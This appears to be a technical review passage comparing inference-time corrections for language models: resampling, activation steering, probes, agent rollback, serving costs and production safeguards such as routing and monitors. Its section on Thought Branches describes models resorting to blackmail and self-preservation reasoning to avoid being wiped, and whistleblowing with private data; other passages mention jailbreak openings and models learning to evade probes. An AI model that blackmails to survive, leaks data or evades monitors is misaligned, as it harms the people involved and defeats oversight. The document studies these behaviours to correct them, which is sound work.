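In the survey by Wehner and colleagues, methods that change a model's representations controlled its behaviour better than decoding-based methods in five of the seven papers (71%) that compared them. This seems to favour editing, but if each kind of method were equally likely to do better in any given paper, a result at least this favourable to editing would occur about 23% of the time. The survey's systematic search covered papers up to August 2024, and its count includes some methods that change weights.

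An operator can also learn little about resampling from the figure, because the decoding-based methods shift next-token probabilities, often by contrasting two sets of predictions, and do not discard finished drafts. Wehner and colleagues warn that most of the comparisons come from papers about representation methods, which biases the count in favour of those methods. Only three of the comparisons with decoding covered general abilities, though editing did better in all three.

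Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, put an activation edit directly beside best-of-n selection. Their method extends RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024. A small network called a value function reads the model's last-layer activations and estimates the reward that the finished reply will earn. At each token, the software looks for a change u to the activation h that raises this estimate, by repeating the step

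$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha \nabla V(h + u)$$

In most of the tests it took 100 such steps with α = 0.5. Pref-CTRL keeps this procedure but also trains the value function to give higher scores to replies people preferred than to ones they rejected, and to keep its scores for the model's own replies close to its scores for the preferred ones.

The main test used Hermes 3 8B and 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Three language models acted as judges, comparing each reply with the one people had preferred. The table shows how often each judge chose the model's reply. CAST is the conditional steering method described earlier.

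| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 85.3% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| CAST | 86.0% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| RE-Control | 85.5% | 84.0% | 73.1% |
| Pref-CTRL | 85.7% | 84.3% | 73.6% |

With 1,000 prompts, differences of two or three points can easily arise by chance. The only clear advantage over best-of-n is about five points with the DeepSeek judge, and the results from the other two judges do not confirm it. RE-Control has almost the same advantage with the DeepSeek judge, so the new training objective is probably not the reason for it.

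The comparison also does not report the number of drafts, which affects how strong best-of-n can be. Beirami and colleagues' bound implies that the best of two drafts can beat a fresh draft at most 67% of the time, while the best of 64 can do so up to 98% of the time. Ashrafi and colleagues also do not give the two methods equal computation. They report the diversity and coherence of edited replies but not of best-of-n replies, and their win rate combines harmlessness with helpfulness and detail. The methods perform similarly on this test, but the results do not show which is better at preventing unsafe replies.

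Editing activations to raise a learned score risks over-optimisation, as best-of-n does. When Ashrafi and colleagues used more or larger steps than in their chosen settings, the finished replies earned lower rewards. The value function evidently stops predicting reward well when the edits raise its estimate too far.

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides a second comparison, testing best-of-64, RE-Control and a beam search over blocks of tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The paper's own method, SEA, belongs to neither family. It starts from a complete draft, represented by a score for every vocabulary token at every position. It repeatedly adjusts all the scores together, with some random noise, to raise both the reward and the reply's probability under the original model. It then converts the scores back into text and has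 the model rewrite the result to fix repetition and unfinished sentences.

| Method | Harmful replies | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.4% | 62% | 100% |
| Best-of-64 | 8.9% | 72% | 98% |
| Beam search | 6.4% | 64% | 98% |
| RE-Control | 7.7% | 74% | 99% |
| SEA | 3.9% | 76% | 99% |

On the 520 requests in the harm test, RE-Control gave about 40 harmful replies, compared with 46 for best-of-64 and 33 for beam search. The truthfulness test had only 100 questions, and RE-Control beat best-of-64 by two answers. These results do not show whether activation editing or selection works better. Yuan and colleagues timed best-of-n and SEA but not RE-Control, so it is unclear how much computation RE-Control used.

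SEA's advantage was much larger on a weaker model with 1 billion parameters, which gave harmful replies to 66.0% of requests. Best-of-32 reduced this to 43.7%, and doubling the drafts did not help, since best-of-64 gave 43.9%. SEA reduced it to 5.6%. This fits the earlier calculations, in which selection does poorly when most drafts are bad. But it is weak evidence that following the reward's gradient works better than sampling, because SEA still reduced harmful replies to 19.6% without the reward model, about three quarters of its full effect. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the random search. The final rewriting step may also have contributed, but they did not test it separately.

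Another result suggests that the sampling settings differed between methods. On competition mathematics problems, the best of eight drafts earned an average reward of 4.84, while single replies earned 6.19. Except by chance, the best of eight drafts cannot average a lower reward than a single draft from the same distribution. The single replies may have come from a setting that favours the most probable token.

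Changing the probabilities has a clearer advantage over selecting among drafts when an attacker supplies a harmful opening. In a test with 50 harmful requests, attacks on best-of-n succeeded more often as the opening grew longer, while SEA's results stayed stable. Best-of-n can only choose among drafts that continue from that opening, whereas SEA can make a refusal more likely at every later position. Activation edits might share this advantage, but the experiment did not test them.

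### Sampled and inserted reasoning

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares resampling with inserting text into a model's reasoning. One scenario, designed by Lynch and colleagues, tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm that day and that he is having an affair. A second scenario tests whistleblowing, in which the model reveals private information to a third party.

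The researchers studied four open reasoning models in the blackmail scenario, starting with 20 pieces of reasoning from each model that had led to blackmail. They resampled the reasoning 100 times from each sentence onward. To measure a sentence's influence on the decision, they compared the outcomes when the model wrote a different sentence with the outcomes when the original stayed.

The comparison then worked as follows:

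1. Choose the five most influential positions in a piece of reasoning.
2. At each position, insert a sentence meant to discourage the behaviour. It might express doubt or an ethical concern, mention consequences or alternatives, question the plan, or suggest a pause.
3. Let the model continue, and measure how much the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing changes.

Macar and colleagues inserted sentences from four sources. They wrote some by hand, took some from other models' reasoning, and took others from the same model's reasoning in a different run. They got the rest by sampling candidates from the model at the chosen position and keeping those with the intended meaning, so the model might have produced these sentences there anyway.

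Sentences from the first three sources usually had almost no effect on the final decision. Sampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. Inserting sentences at random positions produced a similar pattern.

They also examined the text just after each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it while keeping its plan, or changed its plan:

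| Scenario and response | Sampled in place | Handwritten | Same model, another run | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: ignored | 11.4% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 21.1% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| Blackmail: changed plan | 67.4% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Whistleblowing: ignored | 7.1% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 5.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
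| Whistleblowing: changed plan | 87.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 70.5% |

The models ignored sampled sentences at most about half as often as the other sentences. The gap in how often the sentences changed the model's plan was smaller, especially for blackmail, where sampled sentences led by only 2.7 percentage points. A changed plan is also not always a better one. In one example, a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach led the model to consider telling colleagues about the executive's behaviour. The effect on the final decision is therefore stronger evidence than these percentages.

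Sampled sentences may work better because they fit the surrounding reasoning. For example, "However, that's speculative" is about a particular idea, while a general expression of doubt may seem out of place. Even sentences written by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities had less effect than sampled ones.

The advantage did not fully extend to mathematics. On MATH problems, the models ignored 32.3% of sampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, and handwritten sentences changed the plan more often. A correction to a calculation probably depends less on the surrounding text than a doubt about a strategy does.

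All the competing interventions were text, so the study is relevant to activation editing only by analogy. Like inserted text, a strong steering vector can put a model in a state it would not have reached on its own, and McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes returned to its subject despite irrelevant steering. But a vector can act on every token, while an inserted sentence appears once and later text can override it. The results don't show which would work better against blackmail.

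In the study's experiments more relevant to backtracking, Macar and colleagues kept resampling until a deleted idea stayed out of the reasoning, because models often restate deleted ideas. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the decision. Plans for using the affair were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more. A system that deleted only the line "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" would probably achieve little. It would have to remove the plan and check that it did not return.

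They also tested whether misleading information continues to affect a model after someone removes it. For 40 multiple-choice questions, they gave a model a hint favouring a wrong answer and chose reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. If a misleading note affects the refund agent in the same way, deleting the note will not be enough. The system will need to return to a point before the agent began reasoning from it.

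Macar and colleagues regard the cost as the main limitation of their approach, which for now suits offline analysis better than live monitoring.

### Backtracking and then steering

An operator can combine methods. Wehner and colleagues found four papers that combined representation methods with prompting, fine-tuning or decoding, and in all four the combination worked better than either method alone. Researchers typically tried combinations when the representation method had not beaten the alternative by itself, so these four results may not reflect how often combinations help.

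In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) combine backtracking with activation steering. They first train a probe on each attention head to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, and keep the 24 heads whose probes are most accurate. Attention heads are the units within each attention layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Each probe's weights, θ, also serve as the steering vector for its head.

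During generation, the method works in four steps:

1. After each new token, the probes read the selected heads. The software averages their estimates to get the probability d that the answer has become untruthful.
2. If d is below a threshold β, generation continues without an edit.
3. If d exceeds β, the software deletes the last 10 tokens.
4. The model writes the answer again from that point, while the software adds rθ to each selected head's output. The strength is r = αd, so a worse deviation receives a stronger edit.

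For example, suppose β = 0.5, α = 60, and the probes estimate a deviation probability of 0.6 after token 25. The software keeps the first 15 tokens and steers the rest with a strength of 36.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model can score well on truthfulness by saying very little, so they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The constant edit in the table steers selected attention heads at every generated token. SADI also steers selected parts of the network, but scales the edit to the input.

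| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% |
| Constant edit | 94.5% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| SADI | 77.7% | 98.5% | 76.6% |
| CAST | 67.7% | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| Backtracking and steering, trained probes | 93.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Backtracking and steering, averages | 88.4% | 95.0% | 83.9% |

The last version needs no probe training. It compares each activation with the average truthful and untruthful activations, and steers along the difference between the two averages. Backtracking and steering had a higher combined score than the constant edit because it kept more answers informative. Its answers were no more truthful, which suggests that its main benefit was a smaller side effect.

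The ablations show how much each part of the trained-probe version contributes. The last column gives the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first:

| Version | Combined score | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.6% | 48.7% |
| Same strength for every triggered edit | 82.1% | 43.0% |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6% | 41.9% |
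| No backtracking | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| No correction | 66.5% | 33.4% |

Backtracking made the largest difference. Without it, the combined score fell below that of the uncorrected model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an edit comes too late once the model has written the untruthful words, and the earlier experiments with harmful openings support this conclusion. Results were also worse when the decision was based on the question alone, since it is often hard to tell from a question that the answer will be false.

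Adjusting the strength of the edit is less clearly useful. It helped on multiple-choice questions but slightly lowered the combined score for written answers. That score also dropped sharply when the researchers raised the threshold β to 0.6. Missed errors seem a more likely explanation than the excessive edits they suggest, because under their formula a higher threshold triggers fewer edits.

The ablations do not test deleting 10 tokens and sampling again without an edit, which is the most important condition for comparing the two families. The baselines also omit best-of-n. This method clearly needs backtracking to succeed, but the experiment does not show how much the steering adds.

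The method's probes and vectors from TruthfulQA transferred reasonably well to other factual questions. They raised a multiple-choice score from 49.5% to 59.3% on questions from Google users and from 61.2% to 67.6% on trivia. The constant edit reached 56.5% and 66.5%, respectively. Rolling back 10 tokens suits short answers like these, but it would not reach the refund agent's mistake if the agent had misread the request several paragraphs earlier.

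### Using activations to judge outputs

A system can also use a model's activations to decide which outputs to keep, without editing them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, in long answers by Gemma 3 12B:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
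2. If the probability is high enough, the software asks the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. The model writes 32 responses. A majority vote decides between the possible actions, and a further probe picks the best response that takes the chosen one.
4. The software inserts that response into the answer, and the model continues from there.

The probes' scores also served as rewards for training the model, so the full system changes the model's weights. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors after training, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from the model writing more accurately after corrections were inserted into its answer. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit does not require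 retraining.

One of the researchers' tests compared two detectors unusually cleanly, because both selected from the same responses. The untrained model wrote 256 responses to each suspected hallucination, and the researchers selected among them either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade them from 1 to 10. Responses selected with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of its corrections that its written grades did not reflect.

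The full system still made errors at every stage. Its probes caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the hallucinations caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. Answers with inserted corrections contained about 7% fewer factual claims, so a small part of the improvement may come from saying less. In rare cases, repeated insertions made the text break down. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, so some errors common to both steps may have gone unnoticed, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

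Reading activations is less risky than changing them because it does not change the model's computation. If a probe is wrong, the software rejects a good draft or accepts a bad one, and the operator can measure how often each happens. The unedited model could have written any draft the software selects. A badly chosen edit can change every later token, including those in replies that needed no correction.

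An edit can also make a probe unreliable. Cheng and colleagues use the same vector θ to detect untruthful answers and to steer away from them. If the software reads a head's output x after adding the edit, the probe's estimate that the answer is truthful becomes

$$\sigma(\theta \cdot (x + r\theta)) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + r\|\theta\|^2)$$

where σ converts a score into a probability. The estimate rises whenever r is positive, even if the text is no more truthful than before. The operator therefore needs a separate check, such as a classifier that reads the reply, to find out whether the edit worked.

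Selecting outputs by a probe's score carries the same over-optimisation risk as selecting with a reward model, but best-of-n limits how much it can raise any draft's probability. Editing activations to raise a score, as RE-Control does, has no equivalent limit. It can produce activations that never occur in normal use, for which the value function may be very inaccurate.

A model trained on a probe's score may also learn to score well on the probe without improving its behaviour. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model and by also rewarding text that was readable and on topic. Hallucinations fell on a measure separate from the probes, but the researchers accept that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes. A developer who uses a probe this way should keep at least one other detector out of training to check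 whether the behaviour has improved.

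## What each correction costs to run

Few of the comparisons above gave each method the same amount of computation, partly because the methods use different resources. Resampling generates extra tokens for each reply, while activation editing generates few or none but requires preparation and suitable software. A full comparison covers generated tokens, detector calls, waiting time, memory, preparation and access to the model.

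### The account for a 500-token reply

A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A 500-token reply therefore takes about 70 trillion operations.

Best-of-8 generates 4,000 tokens and needs eight scores. Threshold resampling needs 1/s drafts on average, where s is the share of drafts that pass. With the earlier detector, which misses 10% of bad drafts and rejects 2% of good ones, 89% of drafts pass if one in ten is bad, and the average cost is

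$$\frac{500}{0.892} \approx 560 \text{ tokens}$$

If nine in ten drafts are bad, only 19% pass and the average rises to about 2,660 tokens. The table leaves out the work of reading the prompt and running the detector:

| Correction | Tokens generated | Detector calls | Operations by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 70 trillion |
| Threshold resampling, 10% of drafts bad | 560 | 1.1 | 78 trillion |
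| Threshold resampling, 90% of drafts bad | 2,660 | 5.3 | 372 trillion |
| Best-of-8 | 4,000 | 8 | 560 trillion |
| Activation capping | 500 | 0 | 70 trillion |

Detectors vary widely in how much computation they need. A reward model with 7 billion parameters can read a draft using about a tenth of the arithmetic the larger model used to write it. A probe needs only a few thousand operations per token. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) timed two ways of detecting malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. Reading the model's attention added 1% to the running time, and a separate call to the same model added 9%.

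### Time and memory for parallel drafts

A server can generate eight drafts in little more time than one, even though it does eight times the arithmetic. To generate a token, the chip must read all the model's weights from memory, about 140 gigabytes in this example at two bytes per parameter. Reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and the chip can use one read to generate the next token of all eight drafts. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) notes that memory speed limits generation, while arithmetic limits prompt processing because the model handles all the prompt's tokens at once.

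Each draft also takes up memory, because the server stores intermediate results for every token in the context (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them. Drafts written from the same prompt can share the prompt's part of the cache. With a 3,500-token prompt, eight drafts of 500 tokens each need room for 7,500 tokens with sharing and 32,000 without. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that a small L4 chip running Llama 3.1 8B has room for at most 15 separate requests of 4,096 tokens, but 139 if they share 90% of their text.

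Sharing the opening text also speeds up generation. In *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* (2026), servers generated tokens fastest when every request in a batch began with the same text, and a single request with a different beginning cut the rate by nearly half. But *SLIM* (2026) shows that output levels off as the number of requests and the total length of their contexts grow, so extra drafts on a busy server take capacity from other users.

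Best-of-n also delays the first word, because it can't show anything until it has finished and scored every draft. At 60 tokens per second, the user waits more than eight seconds for a 500-token reply. Threshold resampling of whole replies has the same delay, and each rejection adds another eight seconds if the software generates drafts one at a time. An activation edit lets the user read the reply as the model writes it. Reset tokens cause an average delay of about a second on safety prompts.

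Retries rarely have to process the whole prompt again. *TraceLab* (2026) found that two coding agents, Claude and Codex, took about 96% of their prompt tokens from the cache. In one session, however, the server dropped the cached context after the user was inactive for ten minutes, and the model had to process it all again. The same may happen when an agent pauses for a person to review a mistake.

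### Stopping weak drafts early

Best-of-n spends most of its tokens on drafts it will discard. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, reduced this waste by stopping weak drafts before they finish:

1. The software starts a very large number of drafts, sometimes thousands, which fit in memory only while they are short.
2. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the partial drafts.
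3. The software stops a fixed share with the lowest scores, such as half, which leaves room for the others to grow.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the remaining drafts are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

If the software applied the same idea to eight drafts and stopped half of them after every 125 tokens, it would generate

$$125 \times (8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 1{,}875 \text{ tokens}$$

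instead of 4,000. It would need 14 scores instead of eight, though on shorter texts.

Speculative rejection works only if partial scores predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 drafts, a perfect cutoff after 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still kept the best draft, but nobody can know that cutoff in advance. With Llama 3 8B, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 chips to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one. Part of the gap may come from the software, since Sun and colleagues ran best-of-n with a standard library but wrote their own efficient code for speculative rejection.

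GPT-4 Turbo compared the quality of replies from speculative rejection and best-of-3,840 with that of replies from best-of-120. On average, speculative rejection won 66% of its comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%. But on Mistral 7B, best-of-3,840 won 76% and speculative rejection won 69%.

Early stopping has two weaknesses as a safety measure. A draft that begins well and turns harmful near the end will survive the early rounds. The method also imitates best-of-n with thousands of drafts, so it carries the same risk of over-optimising the reward model's score. The extra scoring also adds computation, which SAFFRON-1 later reduced in its own search.

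### The running cost of an activation edit

Capping adds almost no arithmetic. In a model whose vectors have 8,192 numbers, finding the component along the chosen direction takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. Adding the correction takes the same again. If the software caps 16 layers, as Lu and colleagues did with Llama 3.3 70B, the total per token is about

$$16 \times 4 \times 8{,}192 \approx 0.5 \text{ million operations}$$

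This is about 0.0004% of the 140 billion operations that the model itself performs.

Measured slowdowns are much larger, because arithmetic isn't the main limit on speed. A graphics chip runs a model as a long series of small programs, and the computer's main processor launches each one. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that launching these programs took about 21% of each step when an H100 chip ran a 7-billion-parameter model for a single request. CUDA graphs remove this delay by recording the series once and replaying it as a unit.

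If an edit is written as ordinary Python code, the software can't use such a recording. *OrigaMI* (2026) reports that steering a single layer increased the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, both research tools.

Software designed for serving models has much lower overhead. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, added steering to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, using vectors of zeros so that the edits would not change the replies. These are the reductions in tokens per second compared with unmodified vLLM, for replies of up to 128 tokens (short) and up to 2,048 (long):

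| Edit | One request, short | One request, long | Batch, short | Batch, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

The slowdown is probably smaller on large models, which spend more time on each layer. But timing edits with vectors of zeros doesn't capture changes in reply length. Ong and colleagues found that many edits make replies longer or shorter. If an edit makes replies 20% longer, the model has to generate 20% more tokens.

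When failures are rare, editing may be no more efficient than threshold resampling. Editing with a single vector reduced batch output by 4% to 12% in these tests, while threshold resampling generates 12% more tokens when one draft in ten is bad. Editing is clearly more efficient than best-of-8, or than resampling when most drafts are bad.

Newer tools may reduce the overhead further. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a plug-in that lets operators change activations, which standard vLLM doesn't allow, and includes the edit in the CUDA graph. They report only "a small decoding overhead". In an earlier test on a small model, Ko and Chen measured 2.71 seconds for steering with their plug-in, 2.67 seconds for vLLM without steering, and 25.1 seconds for steering with the Hugging Face library.

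Software support for more selective edits is less complete. *OrigaMI* reports that EasySteer's fastest mode can't run probes or conditional steering, although *OrigaMI*'s software can. Capping should be easier to support because it performs the same operations at every token, adding zero when the component is within range.

More complex edits can also require more compute. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes the overhead of fixed vectors as negligible, but its own method, which computes a new edit for each token, takes 1.39 to 1.52 times as long to generate text. HyperSteer computes its vector once, so it adds no compute per token, but processing the prompt takes more than three times as much compute. The method in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) ranks the layers before generating text, which slows short replies more than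 long ones.

An edit that changes the activations of prompt tokens also invalidates cached results from an unedited run, so the server has to process the prompt again whenever someone switches the edit on or off. Editing only the activations of reply tokens avoids this.

### Preparing an edit

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) notes that all such methods need contrasting examples, and that most also need a search for the parts of the network to edit. Collecting the activations takes no more memory than ordinary use of the model. The search can be much more expensive. Suppose an operator tests 80 layers at five strengths, with 100 prompts for each combination and 500 tokens per reply:

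$$80 \times 5 \times 100 \times 500 = 20 \text{ million tokens}$$

Best-of-8 generates 3,500 extra tokens per reply, so after about 5,700 replies it would use as many extra tokens as the search did, about 20 million. Threshold resampling, with 60 extra tokens per reply, would take about 330,000 replies. A service with few customers might therefore never save as many tokens as the search used, while a large service could do so within hours.

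The 20 million tokens don't include tests for side effects, and the operator may need to repeat the search for each new model. The Assistant Axis alone required hundreds of thousands of replies before anyone set the cap. Before resampling, someone also has to build the detector and measure its errors. But an operator who changes models can often keep the detector and only measure its miss rate again.

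An instruction in the prompt needs much less preparation. *On representation steering* estimates that an instruction of 50 to 400 tokens adds 0.2% to 1.6% to the computation when the context is 512 tokens long. That estimate seems to leave out the initial processing of the instruction, but a server can cache the result and reuse it.

### Saving an agent's state

Rollback for agents adds overhead because the software must save the environment as well as the text. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox, an isolated environment for an agent to work in, that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the paper's coding tasks, a step changed on average 12% of the data in running programs and 0.005% of the data in files.

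To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and starts a new one on top, so a rollback only has to switch back to the earlier layers. To save a running program, it keeps a frozen copy from which it can start a fresh one. The table compares average times with those of two other sandboxes, E2B and CubeSandbox, and with a simple method that copies the original files and repeats the agent's actions:

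| System | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| Copy files and repeat actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's next response, so saving causes no delay. Dong and colleagues tested it on searches that restored an earlier state about 28 times per task. An agent that rolls back only to correct mistakes would restore much less often, so the time needed to save at every step would matter more.

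Even slow checkpoints can save time overall. In the earlier 20-step example, saving at every step meant repeating about 15 fewer steps than restarting. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 3.3 seconds per step for an agent doing command-line tasks, so avoiding those steps would save about 50 seconds. Making 20 checkpoints at E2B's speed would take 21 seconds.

The result can be different when many agents share a machine. Wu and colleagues found that a file snapshot took roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds and saving running programs took 0.7 to 1 second, but 64 simultaneous saves of 1 gigabyte took 47 seconds. They then ran 96 sandboxes on one machine and made each crash once. Tasks with Claude Code took these times:

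| Recovery method | Time per task |
|---|---|
| No crash and no checkpoints | 126 s |
| Crab | 127 s |
| Restart from the beginning | 201 s |
| Save everything at every step | 476 s |

So saving everything was slower than starting again. Crab avoids most of this work by checking after each step whether any files or running programs have changed. It saved nothing in the 70% to 87% of steps where neither had changed. Wu and colleagues compared its decisions with manual labels for 2,063 steps and found no missed changes.

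Saving only part of the state uses fewer resources but can make recovery fail. On the command-line tasks, restoring the conversation alone led to a correct result in 8% to 13% of runs, and restoring the files as well raised this to between 28% and 42%. On code repair, where few programs have to keep running, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time. These tests used crashes, so they show whether the saved state is complete, not whether the agent would avoid repeating a mistake.

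Rollback can also save tokens. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 used half its tokens undoing its own mistakes with ordinary commands. Wu and colleagues estimate that a rollback tool would have cut the run from 434 seconds to 307.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns users of its software that checkpoint storage grows with the number of runs, the number of snapshots and the size of each snapshot, and that they must delete old checkpoints themselves. For example, 100 runs with 20 full snapshots each, at 185 megabytes per snapshot, would take up 370 gigabytes.

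Saving only what has changed reduces this, but some tools can't keep doing so after a rollback. *Planarian* (2026) explains that CRIU, a common tool for saving running programs, must make a full checkpoint after each restore, and describes a workaround. DeltaBox's frozen copies also accumulate, and when nothing limited them, they increased memory use 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. Its remedies include deleting copies the agent can no longer return to and not saving after steps that only read files. If the agent later returns to such a step, DeltaBox repeats the reads.

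### Access to the model

A customer of a hosted model can usually resample replies, choose the best of several or restart a task, since these methods need only the model's text. The customer pays for the discarded tokens. Customers who control the agent's environment can also roll back to a checkpoint. Editing activations, or reading them with a probe, requires access to the model's weights or the provider's help.

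An operator who runs an open-weight model has full access to it but must supply the hardware. The weights in the example take up 140 gigabytes, so they need at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory for the context.

The operator also needs software that can apply an edit to one request without affecting others in the same batch. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool published by the UK government, can do this and works with models of up to a trillion parameters. In a test that only read activations from one layer, it ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM.

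Researchers can sometimes avoid hosting the model themselves. *NNsight and NDIF* describes a shared service that hosts open-weight models and runs users' experiments on the models' internals. The service is designed for scientific study, so a business that wanted to correct its agent would probably still need to host the model or persuade the model's provider to apply the edit.

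## Choosing a correction for a deployed system

Companies that host their own models can read and edit activations as well as discard outputs. But the corrections that Anthropic and OpenAI describe publicly work almost entirely on outputs. The companies stop the model, pass the request to another model, or have an agent try a different action.

### What developers do in production

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, on 9 June 2026, it described a correction that routes some requests to a different model. Classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier triggers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For developers using the programming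 interface, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a different default, in which the software blocks flagged requests and returns a reason, and the developer decides whether to retry with another model.

Resampling would not serve the same purpose, because the danger is how much a very capable model could help an attacker, and every new draft would come from the same capable model, Fable.

Routing lowers performance somewhat. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Opus took over partway through 20.9% of Fable's attempts. Fable scored 84.3% with these safeguards and 88.0% without them, while Opus alone scored 82.7%. If the whole loss came from the interrupted attempts, those attempts scored about 18 points lower on average than they would have without the safeguards.

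Anthropic designed the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding. Better training can ease this trade-off. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

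OpenAI began testing a similar system in ChatGPT in September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system may switch models when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional subjects. Switching happens message by message and is temporary, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. That October, OpenAI said it was using the system for conversations that showed signs of acute distress.

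For agents, the closest production equivalent of threshold resampling is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks each potentially risky action before it runs. If the classifier blocks an action, the software tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands over to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

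OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released in September 2026, reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may finish before the monitor reacts, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. It advises them to keep the records and have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended work, rather than retry automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that monitoring covers all tool-using requests to Astra, although the developer documentation excludes requests made through the Chat Completions interface.

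Anthropic warns that rewinding Claude Code does not restore files that the agent changed with shell commands. The user decides when to rewind, and no public evidence shows that either company's agents roll back automatically after an error in production.

The clearest public evidence of activation editing in a commercial product comes from a safeguard that Anthropic quickly withdrew. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card for Fable 5, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's usefulness for building frontier language models through methods including "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without showing users when it did so. The safeguard was meant to weaken the model's help with certain tasks rather than correct its mistakes. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic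 expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers and developers objected, the company apologised and replaced it with visible routing.

In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explains that it hid the safeguard because users can work around a visible one more easily, which would force it to flag more harmless requests. But users may rely on a weakened answer if they don't know it was weakened. According to Anthropic's revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard also caused repeated reasoning failures, though the card doesn't identify which method was responsible.

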